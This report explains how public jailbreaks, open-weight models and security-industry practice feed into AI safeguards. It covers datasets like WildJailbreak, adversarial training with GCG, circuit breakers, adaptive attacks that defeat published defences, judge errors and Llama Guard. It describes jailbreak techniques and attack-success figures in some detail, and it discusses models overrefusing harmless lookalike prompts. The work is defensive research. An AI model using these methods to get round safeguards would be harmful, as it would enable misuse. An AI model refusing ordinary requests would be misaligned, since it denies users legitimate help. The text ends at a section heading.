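# Open-weight models and public attacks as material for AI safeguards

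## How computer security turns attack tools into defences, and what AI borrows

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers that determine what a model produces from a given input. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the most advanced closed ones.

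Developers of both kinds of model add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for example with making a weapon. A developer can train the model itself to refuse, or put a safeguard around it, such as a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model that anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes tools that screen prompts and check responses as a starting point for companies that build products on someone else's open-weight model.

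A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups jailbreaks with fine-tuning attacks in a class it calls misuse enablement. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can fine-tune it again to stop refusing. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or another party's with their consent, to find its failures. In automated red-teaming, a program or another model carries out the attacks.

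Jailbreaks and capable models to practise them on are both publicly available. Computer security firms have faced a similar situation for more than twenty years, since anyone can download working attack tools. They responded by using those tools to build defences, and AI developers now do much the same with public jailbreaks and open-weight models. How much protection this gives AI developers depends on how closely their situation resembles the one in which security firms developed the practice.

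### From a published exploit to a detection rule

Computer security turns attacks into defences in a four-step cycle. A defender obtains an attack, reproduces it in a laboratory, uses it to write either a fix for the underlying flaw or a rule that detects the attack, and then distributes that fix or rule and tests it where it will run.

In 2003 H. D. Moore worked as a penetration tester, someone who breaks into a client's network with permission to show where it is weak. Many exploits, programs that use a flaw to get into a system, were already public. But Moore (2010) recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that most were useless to a professional because they relied on details that held only on particular machines, left the constraints of the flaw undocumented and included obsolete code. In response, he released Metasploit in October 2003, a free framework with a common format for exploits and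 11 exploits included. The second version, in April 2004, had 19, all rewritten from scratch, plus 27 payloads (the code that runs once an exploit has worked). The framework now holds more than 2,000 exploits, and the security company Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. Early critics called it a tool for "script kiddies", people who run attacks they could not write. People still disagree about whether public tools help script kiddies more than they help defenders.

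Penetration testers use Metasploit to find out which machines on a network an attacker could take over. The project's description, which LinuxSecurity carried with the news of a later release, also lists developing signatures for intrusion-detection systems as a use. These systems, which include the widely used Snort and Suricata, watch network traffic and raise an alert when something matches a rule.

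Rule writers need only one successful run of an exploit to write such a rule. They record the traffic from that run and work from the recording, because rebuilding a vulnerable server for every test would take far too long, as Zeiser explained in a post for Cisco's security blog. In the mailing-list thread *Vulnerability vs. Exploit signatures and IPS??*, Jordan Wiens (2005), a network security engineer at the University of Florida, described the procedure for a hypothetical flaw that the defender does not fully understand. The defender waits until Metasploit includes an exploit for the flaw, runs it against a vulnerable server, records the traffic and writes a signature. The signature catches the Metasploit attack every time and raises no false alarms on a large volume of legitimate traffic. But it may match a part of the recording that was only Metasploit's padding, in which case it would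 miss a different exploit for the same flaw or a slightly edited copy of this one.

Emerging Threats' *Detection Exercise* (2025) describes a case from August 2025 in which a member of that team, which writes rules for Snort and Suricata, used a public code repository to write a working rule. The repository held exploits for three flaws in one D-Link router, all of which worked by sending an over-long value to a settings page. The rule writer did not need the router, because a software tool turned the published attacks into a recording of network traffic. A single rule, matching an over-long value sent to any of the three pages, produced three alerts for the three attacks. The same published attacks supplied both the pattern and the test, so the result confirms that the rule works as written. It gives no false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags.

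A rule also has to take little processing time. Suricata first compares traffic with one short string from each rule and evaluates the rest of the rule only where that string occurs. Emerging Threats warns that if the rule's writer picks a common string, the sensor wastes time checking harmless traffic.

Someone then has to check that the rule works on the customer's network, where administrators may have switched it off or connected a sensor in the wrong place. Rapid7's *Testing Snort IDS with Metasploit vSploit Modules* (2011) reports that organisations often struggle to verify this. Rapid7 built Metasploit modules that imitate the traffic of known attacks, and a small dummy web server to answer them, so that nobody has to attack a production machine. An alert shows that the sensor is working and the rule is on, but the modules don't disguise their traffic, so a disguised attack might still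 get through.

### Google's rules for Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that testers use to imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. Its vendor, Fortra, vets buyers, but copies have leaked, and criminals use cracked versions in real intrusions. In November 2022 Google's cloud threat-intelligence team published 165 YARA rules for detecting them. A YARA rule describes a file by the strings and byte sequences it contains, so that a scanner can look for matches.

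To obtain the attack, Google's engineers tracked down 34 cracked releases. According to Security Affairs, these comprised 275 unique program files, with versions ranging from 1.44, released in 2012, to 4.7, the latest at the time. The engineers then took the releases apart and looked for components unique to each version.

They needed that precision because a rule that flagged every copy would also have flagged legitimate tests by paying customers. According to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*, the team therefore left the current version alone and targeted only the older ones. The rules miss intruders who have an up-to-date copy, and the team accepted that gap in exchange for fewer false alarms.

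The samples came from VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. VirusTotal's *Stopping Cobalt Strike with YARA* (2022) describes how to test such rules. The writer starts with a loose rule, which turns up suspicious files that were not in the original set, and tightens it until it finds only Cobalt Strike. The writer runs the rule against VirusTotal's entire collection, and against a set of known harmless software to catch false alarms. The rule is then used for some time to check every new file that people upload, and the writer makes final corrections before release.

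Google released the rules openly so that other vendors could use them in their own products. At least one was still matching malware samples years later. abuse.ch's *MalwareBazaar Database*, a public collection of such samples, lists 27 matches since March 2023 for a rule that detects a component of version 4.5, the latest on 25 January 2026. That is a modest number, and it doesn't show how many cracked copies the rule missed.

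### Malware as training data

Hand-written rules cover attacks one or a few at a time. A machine-learning classifier can learn to tell malicious files from harmless ones if it has examples of both.

For a long time, hardly anybody outside the security companies had a large labelled set of malicious and harmless files for training malware detectors. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) lists the obstacles. Malicious files are easy to get, but copyright often prevents people from sharing harmless software. Even a trained analyst may need a long time to decide whether one file is malicious, and a large download of live malware is dangerous for people who do not know how to handle it. Anderson and Roth therefore published descriptions of 1.1 million Windows files instead of the files themselves. Each entry gives a digital fingerprint for looking up the original file, along with features such as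 its size, the system functions it calls and how often each byte value occurs. Most entries are also labelled malicious or harmless. The labels came from antivirus products, and a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 of them flagged it. Anderson and Roth acknowledge that this made the dataset relatively easy to classify.

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a much larger successor to the EMBER dataset, with 3.2 million files in six formats collected over 64 weeks. They trained a classifier on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12, so every test file was newer than the training files. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier detected 94.48% of the malicious files.

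Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first, and that at least five unrelated products flagged a month or more later. On a score that combines how much malware a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct, where 1 is perfect, their classifier fell from 0.997 in the ordinary test to 0.572 on these files. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the evasive files were mixed with 303,000 harmless ones and the score falls when the targets are rare. But rarity can't explain most of it, because the classifier scored 0.899 in another test with the same harmless files and only 2,709 malicious ones, from malware families absent from the training data. Malware that had already evaded other detectors was much harder for the classifier to detect than malware from a new family.

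Publishing the first EMBER dataset helped research on both defence and attacks. About 36% of the papers that cited it dealt with defence and 18% with attacks, such as ways for malware to evade classifiers. GPT-4o helped to sort the papers into these categories.

### The AI counterparts

Public jailbreak collections are the AI counterpart of exploit databases. Both gather attacks that many people found separately into one place where defenders can look them up. Exploit-DB, the best-known exploit database, held about 45,000 entries from more than 9,000 authors in 2023. Automated red-teaming tools are the counterpart of penetration-testing tools like Metasploit. For instance, the open tool garak sends known attacks to a model and records which of them work.

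Guard models are the AI counterpart of malware detectors. Developers train them on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, much as Joyce and colleagues trained malware detectors on labelled malicious and benign files. Both involve a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

In this cycle, a researcher can use an open-weight model as the laboratory target, like the vulnerable server in Wiens's example, or as the attacker that writes new jailbreaks. A developer can also fine-tune a model on the attacks that succeeded against it, but this is only loosely equivalent to a software patch, because a patch corrects an identifiable fault in the code and a model's weights contain no faulty line that a programmer could find and rewrite.

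Some of this should carry over to AI. According to NIST, the same techniques for getting round a model's restrictions often work on different kinds of models and for different kinds of misuse, so a jailbreak found on one model may help people defend another.

### Four conditions

Even when a defender completes every step of the cycle, whether the result protects anyone depends on four conditions. These apply to an AI safeguard built from public attacks just as they do to a Snort rule.

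1. Defenders can reproduce the attack. Emerging Threats could do so with the D-Link flaws because the exploits were public and detailed enough to replay. The team warns that such material disappears quite frequently, especially for household devices, when researchers delete their code or their blogs. In the case of one flaw from 2024, the original link was dead and the exploit code was lost. Somebody had archived the write-up, which was luckily detailed enough for a rule.

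2. The defence catches variants. The D-Link rule has a good chance of this, since it matches the over-long value that triggers the flaw, and another exploit for the same flaw would have to send one too. Matthew Watchinski (2005), research director at the security company Sourcefire, described a rule that fails, in the thread where Wiens posted. It matched a boastful word that the author of one public exploit had left in the code. The exploit worked equally well without the word, so any competent attacker could delete it and pass unnoticed. (Sourcefire sold rules of the better sort, as Watchinski cheerfully admitted.) Polymorphic malware does this kind of editing automatically: it changes its own code from one copy to the next while its behaviour stays the same, and a rule that matches a fixed string in one copy misses the next.

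3. The fix reaches running systems. Emerging Threats still writes rules in the format of Suricata 5, several releases old, because every later version can run them as well. Customers who have not upgraded get the new rules along with everyone else. Unpatched machines are the standard failure. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017 through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier. The patch worked, and it did nothing for the computers whose owners had not installed it.

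4. The attacker must pass through the defended system. An intrusion-detection sensor at the edge of a company's network meets this condition for attacks from the internet, because traffic to the machines inside has to cross the point that the sensor watches. Fortra's vetting of Cobalt Strike buyers does not. It stops a criminal who tries to buy a licence, but one who downloads a cracked copy never deals with Fortra at all. Those copies are just as powerful as the licensed product, Google's Greg Sinclair told readers of the team's announcement, and the main thing their users give up is easy upgrades.

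## Public jailbreak collections and the models trained on them

A person can write a rule from a single published exploit, but training a model to resist jailbreaks takes thousands of labelled examples, which public collections now supply. A collection with hundreds of thousands of prompts may contain only a few hundred distinct tricks, so its size can be misleading. It also matters whether a collection includes harmless prompts that look like attacks.

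### Where the prompts come from

The simplest collections are lists of harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. AdvBench, from 2023, is one of the best known. AdvBench's creators wrote five examples and had an uncensored version of the Vicuna chatbot generate more, according to *SecureBreak* (Arazzi, Kembu and Nocera, 2026). Researchers take a request from such a list that a model refuses, apply a jailbreak technique to it and see whether the model now answers.

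Competitions produce finished attacks. The 2023 HackAPrompt contest collected about 600,000 prompts, according to *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025). The same researchers ran a much smaller contest at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a model for Italian and English. The contest produced 1,364 conversations with about three attack prompts in each, and the researchers labelled every conversation by hand with the techniques it contained. Such labels are scarce; Anthropic, for example, published a large set of red-teaming transcripts in 2022 but never released its technique tags. Competition data also reflects the tasks that the organisers set. Some of the students had to make the model reveal a hidden word or invent facts, and a defender may learn little from those prompts about requests for dangerous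 help.

Other collections are generated by programs. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 912 jailbreak strategies with 125 harmful requests to produce 114,000 prompts, and fine-tuned models on the more effective ones to write new jailbreaks. The strategies came from WildJailbreak, a dataset published to help people defend models, so the same material was used for both defense and attack, much as the EMBER malware data was.

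JailbreakDB, the largest public collection, pools the others. It is described in *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. Each entry has five fields: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompt, a jailbreak label, the source, and a label for whether the prompt uses an evasion tactic. The last field is important because the "jailbreak" entries include harmful requests that use no evasion tactic. No field records which model a prompt worked on, so a defender who wants to reproduce an attack has to find that out by testing.

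Arazzi and colleagues built a dataset of 3,059 responses from seven small open-weight models to 100 harmful questions. Two annotators marked about 40% of the responses as unsafe. Developers can use these labels to train a filter that checks a model's output, regardless of the prompt.

### From chat logs to 5,688 tactics

WildJailbreak is worth examining closely because its creators documented how they made it and then trained models with parts of it left out. A team from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities built it with a method called WildTeaming, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the dataset and the method.

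The team started with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public logs of conversations between ordinary users and chatbots. Some of those users had tried on their own initiative to get round a model's refusals. The team took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and sent each prompt to Tulu 2 7B, an open-weight model with light safety training. They kept the prompts whose replies Llama Guard classified as harmful, about 16,850 in total.

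Next, the team read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. For each prompt in the collection, GPT-4 then extracted the plain request and listed the tactics around it, defining any that were new. Typical tactics include opening with a disclaimer or hiding the harm in a joke. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, about six per prompt, many of them repeated. Because it sometimes gave the same tactic different names, the team compared definitions to remove duplicates. They converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped nearby definitions into 5,688 clusters.

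The team got far fewer clusters from other sources: 510 from 666 prompts in DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of jailbreaks written by users, and 66 from 500 prompts in HH-RLHF, a public safety-training set. Part of the gap is due to sample size, since the chat logs supplied at least 25 times as many prompts. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, and it was 6.3 for the chat logs, 6.6 for DAN and 1.8 for HH-RLHF.

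WildTeaming makes a new attack by sampling several tactics and using a model, such as the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B, to rewrite a plain harmful request with them. Two small classifiers discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer have harmful intent, and the model then rewrites the request again.

The team compared WildTeaming with PAIR, an earlier method in which one model keeps revising its attack after seeing the target's replies. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer according to a judge, which is usually another model. The two methods were about equal at finding a single working jailbreak for each request, with success rates of 93.1% for WildTeaming and 94.3% for PAIR against the open-weight model Vicuna 7B. The team then allowed 30 tries per request and averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five different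 attacks. WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. Another method, AutoDAN, scored 19.4%, roughly the score for nearly always finding one attack and never a second. The second measure is more useful for collecting training data, because a model trained on many copies of one attack may learn only that attack.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

WildJailbreak has 261,534 records of four kinds. Each record pairs a prompt with the response a model should learn to give. The table below has an example of each kind, using the mild topic of ebooks. The plain benign question comes from the dataset, and the other three entries illustrate what its counterparts would look like.

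| Kind of record | Number | Ebook version | Response to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | Where can I download pirated copies of a new novel? | Refusal |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | What are legitimate platforms for downloading copyright-free ebooks? | Helpful answer |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | The piracy question, wrapped in a long role-play about an archivist | Refusal |
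| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | The legitimate question, wrapped in a similar role-play | Helpful answer |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. WildTeaming made plain prompts adversarial by adding two to seven tactics to each.

The two benign kinds are benign lookalikes, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Suppose a developer trains a model only on harmful prompts, many of which use role-play, and the correct response is always a refusal. The model could get all the role-play prompts right by refusing any elaborate role-play. It would then also refuse a novelist, or a user who asks about copyright-free books in an odd way. If the training data also includes harmless requests that use the same kind of role-play, paired with helpful answers, that shortcut stops working and the model has to respond to what the user is asking for.

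The team tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on different parts of WildJailbreak, together with 300,000 general instruction examples from which they had removed refusals. The full version used 50,000 records of each kind. The first three columns of figures in the table give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of adversarial benign prompts the model refused. Lower figures are better in every column.

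| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | DAN jailbreaks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Both adversarial kinds | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

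Without benign records, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 1.7% to 0.2%. For almost any product, that reduction is far too small to justify refusing so many harmless prompts.

The team concludes that all four kinds are indispensable, but the evidence is much stronger for the adversarial benign records than for the plain benign ones. Adding adversarial benign records to adversarial harmful ones cut refusals of harmless adversarial prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%. Adding plain benign records to plain harmful ones had a smaller effect, cutting refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 10.4% to 6.4%.

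The benign lookalikes also seem to have made the model harder to jailbreak. DAN jailbreaks succeeded 44.3% of the time after training with adversarial harmful records alone, and 16.0% of the time when adversarial benign records were added. The model may have learned to judge a request separately from the jailbreak wording around it, which would help it recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is the reason.

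The 1.7% attack success rate for the full dataset understates the model's vulnerability, because the team produced the test attacks with the same method as the training data. The DAN prompts came from elsewhere, and 14.0% of them succeeded. That rate is a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks, but DAN is also public, so the result can't rule out overfitting to public prompts. It is still lower than the 27.3% for a model trained on older public safety data, which had included DAN prompts.

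The model's general ability hardly changed. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and its score on another such test rose. Training on as few as 2,000 records brought a clear improvement, but the team needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to get the model to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly. Developers can instead use the same kind of records to train a guard model and leave the main model unchanged.

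### HarmBench and training against a live attacker

WildJailbreak's attacks are fixed before training begins. In adversarial training, a developer generates attacks against the model as it learns, so the attacks change as the model does. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a well-known version of this method for language models, along with a benchmark to test it on.

HarmBench was built because results could not be compared across papers. Earlier work had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, and changing only how much text the target model was allowed to write could alter the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench standardises such details and supplies 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. It is also designed to avoid requests that a search engine could satisfy. In a small check, one of the researchers found answers on Google to 10 of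 20 AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests that come with specific background material.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, which comes from earlier work on image classifiers:

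$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\,\max_{x \in A(r)} L(\theta, x)\right]$$

θ is the model's weights, r is a harmful request, and A(r) is the set of all prompts an attacker might use to pursue that request. The loss L is high when the model complies. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the prompt that works best against the current weights, and in the outer part, the developer changes the weights so that even this prompt fails, on average over all requests. Nobody can search every possible prompt, so in practice developers use one particular attack to approximate the maximum.

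Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG, an attack that adjusts a prompt piece by piece to make a compliant answer more likely. To decide which change to try, GCG calculates a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. That calculation runs backwards through the whole network and needs every weight. Customers of a closed model receive only text and sometimes a few probabilities, so they can't compute the gradient. The company that runs the model can, but everyone else needs an open-weight model. They can then try the finished attack on a closed model, though it may not work there.

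Mazeika and colleagues call their training method R2D2, for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. It alternates between two steps. In the attack step, GCG changes the prompt x to minimise

$$-\log p_\theta(t \mid x)$$

where t is the start of a compliant answer and p is the probability that the model gives it. In the training step, the weights change to minimise

$$-\log\left(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\right) \;-\; \log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{SFT}}$$

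The first term pushes the model away from the compliant answer, and the second pulls it towards a fixed refusal. The third is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. The two steps have slightly different objectives, so R2D2 only approximates the min-max formula.

GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them a little at a time. In each of 500 rounds, it picks eight attacks, runs five steps of GCG on each and then updates the model. Every 50 rounds, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Building eight attacks from scratch in every round would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

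GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, a version of Mistral 7B. They succeeded 31.8% and 30.2% of the time against the best previous models on this test, Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, the average success rate across all attacks was still lower against both Llama models. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, in which a model writes fluent prompts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may have to train against several kinds of attack.

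The loss in general ability is hard to determine. Mazeika and colleagues report that their model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, while Mistral's chat model scored 6.5. Another team, which included some people who had worked on HarmBench, later reported 7.6 for the same chat model, which would make the loss about three times as large.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed to stop trying to counter individual attacks. They reasoned that there are endless ways to ask for something harmful, but the model still has to produce the harmful answer for any of them to work. They therefore trained the model so that its internal activity breaks down when it starts to produce such an answer.

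The method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and the lookalike questions from XSTest, so benign lookalikes have a part here too. For each text, the method compares the internal representations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the text) of the original model, h₀, with those of the model in training, h. The loss is

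$$L = c_s \,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(h_0(x_s),\, h(x_s)\right)\right) \;+\; c_r \,\left\lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r) \right\rVert_2$$

where x_s is a harmful text and x_r a text from the retain set. The cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. It is 1 when they are aligned and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising the first term turns the representation of harmful text until it has nothing in common with the original, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, stops it from turning any further. The second term keeps the representation of harmless text where it was. At the start of training all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two count equally.

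Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so it seldom reached the internal state that the method must disrupt. Zou and colleagues worked around this by removing the request from some training examples and leaving only the harmful answer.

In tests on HarmBench requests, with no attack and with nine kinds of attack, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. The R2D2 model averaged 31.7%. It did slightly better than the Mistral model with circuit breakers against GCG, the attack R2D2 had trained on (7.8% against 11.2%), but far worse against PAIR (59.9% against 23.3%).

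Zou and colleagues say the method has almost no downside, and scores on standard tests of ability did drop by less than 1%. But Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%, which users would probably notice. Developers also still have to anticipate the kinds of harm they want to prevent, even though they no longer have to anticipate every attack. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted that category best, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms.

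The same data can also be used to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and can halt an answer partway through. In a smaller set of tests on Llama 3, the better of two probes cut the average attack success rate to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers in those tests did not know about the probe.

### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or adjusts after studying the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks got past circuit breakers every time on HarmBench requests.

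Newer training-based defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, trains a model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks in a standard test succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues achieved a 96% success rate. They attribute such failures to training on fixed or weak attacks. They note that in earlier work on image classifiers, training produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used. R2D2 is trained this way, but it was not among the 12 defences they tested.

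Published attacks still work on recent models without adaptation, though their success varies widely. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Hong and colleagues ran 16 of them against six commercially hosted models, using 100 harmful requests. The average success rate was 4.7% on GPT-5.2, 11.0% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 49.2% on DeepSeek-V3. But the most successful single attack reached 41.8% on GPT-5.2 and 68.0% on Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and a developer who discovers it may have just a few examples to learn from.

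### Errors in the scoring

All these success rates depend on a judge, and judges make mistakes. HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on their validation set, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 and 66.9% for Llama Guard. WildTeaming used Llama Guard to select its chat prompts, so some of those 16,850 "successful" jailbreaks probably failed. HarmBench's rules also count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even when the code it writes doesn't run. The rate therefore measures how often a model tries to comply, which may be quite different from how dangerous its answers are.

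A judge can flag harmless responses, which raises the reported success rate, or miss harmful ones, which lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The reported success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. Gao (2026) measured both precision and recall on 596 human-labelled responses in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 40% of a model's responses were harmful, the reported rate would be 47% with the classifier and about 3% with the chat model that had the lowest recall.

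*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges on 100 prompts and responses and chooses Llama Guard because it had the fewest false positives. The stated reason is that it is better to underestimate every attack somewhat than to call harmless answers jailbreaks. That policy is sensible for claims about an attack, but it makes a defence look stronger than it is.

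False positives matter most when an attack makes many attempts. One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and counts a success if any of them works. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false positives, any one of which makes the attack count as a success. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a team from the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance on these responses. These results are consistent with the 93.2% above because the team left out everything the first judge considered safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judges are therefore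 least reliable on the responses that decide whether an attack counts as a success, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Even the same judge can give very different results depending on which prompt it sees alongside a response. Hong and colleagues ran HarmBench's judge twice on one set of saved responses, first with the original harmful request and then with the full jailbreak prompt. The success rate differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on which model had helped to write the attacks. They also tested RPO, a defence that adds a protective text to the prompt, which its developers had optimised against known attacks. RPO raised the success rate of attacks by 3.2 points when scored by their main judge, but lowered it by 2.0 points when scored by a cruder judge that only checks whether the answer opens like a refusal.

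A low attack success rate can mislead even when the judge scores the responses correctly. Ministral 8B, a small open-weight model, answered 55.2% of the harmful requests when Hong and colleagues asked directly, but only 24.8% on average when they used jailbreaks. In some cases the model failed to interpret a request that the attack had disguised as code or spelled backwards. A researcher who tests attacks on such a model could easily mistake that failure for safety and discard an attack that would work on a more capable model.

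## Llama Guard and later open classifiers

Adversarial training and circuit breakers change the main model, so only people who have its weights can use them. A guard model runs separately, so a company can put one in front of a model it rents from somebody else. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and most open guard models since then have kept its basic design.

Companies had built the moderation services available in 2023 to screen what people post online. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama Guard* why Meta didn't reuse one. Each service enforced a fixed policy, and customers couldn't fine-tune the underlying model because they didn't have its weights. None of the services distinguished between judging a user's question and judging an AI's answer.

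### From red-team conversations to labelled pairs

Meta took the attacks for Llama Guard from the red-teaming transcripts that Anthropic published in 2022, keeping only the user's first message from each conversation. An internal version of Llama then answered these messages, complying with some and refusing others. Meta's in-house red team labelled the prompt and the response in each pair as safe or unsafe and gave each a category of harm. After the team discarded badly formatted examples, 13,997 pairs remained.

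The red team marked 6,769 of the prompts and 7,447 of the responses as unsafe. Some harmless prompts must therefore have drawn harmful responses, which is a good reason to check the two separately. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and only 89 for self-harm. Meta set aside a random quarter of the pairs for testing, so its published score for self-harm prompts is based on roughly 22 examples.

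Taking only first messages also excluded attacks that build up over several turns, so the classifier could not learn from them. The people who talked to Anthropic's assistant probably used little disguise, since prompts in HH-RLHF, a related Anthropic dataset, contain few tactics each.

Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the remaining three quarters of the data. It chose the smallest Llama 2 model because a guard model has to run on every message. Training took about one pass through the data on a single machine with eight GPUs.

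### The policy in the prompt

Meta wrote a policy with six categories of harm, including violence and hate, illegal weapons, and criminal planning. Every time Llama Guard runs, its input includes this policy, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, and a description of the answer format. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should answer "safe" if told to judge the user, and "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning if told to judge the chatbot.

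Llama Guard is still a language model, so it writes this verdict as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first token is always "safe" or "unsafe". A language model calculates a probability for every possible token before it writes one, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the classifier's score:

$$s = p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{policy},\ \text{task},\ \text{conversation})$$

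The developer picks a threshold and flags anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms.

A model trained on a single policy may learn to ignore the policy text, since the text never changes. Meta countered this by altering the list of categories during training. In some examples it removed categories that had not been violated and kept the label. In others it removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe". With criminal planning off the list, the zoo suggestion becomes a "safe" example. The model can get such examples right only by reading the list. Meta also shuffled the numbering so that the model couldn't memorise which number meant which harm.

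The paper scores classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between missed harm and false alarms across all thresholds (1 is perfect). On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. Llama Guard had an advantage on this test because the red team that labelled the test prompts had also labelled its training data under the same policy. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847, close to the OpenAI service's 0.856.

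On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when each category came with two to four examples. A developer can therefore adapt the model by editing its prompt. But replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's raised the score by only 0.010, so most of what Llama Guard treats as harmful seems to come from its training.

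### WildGuard adds jailbreaks and refusals

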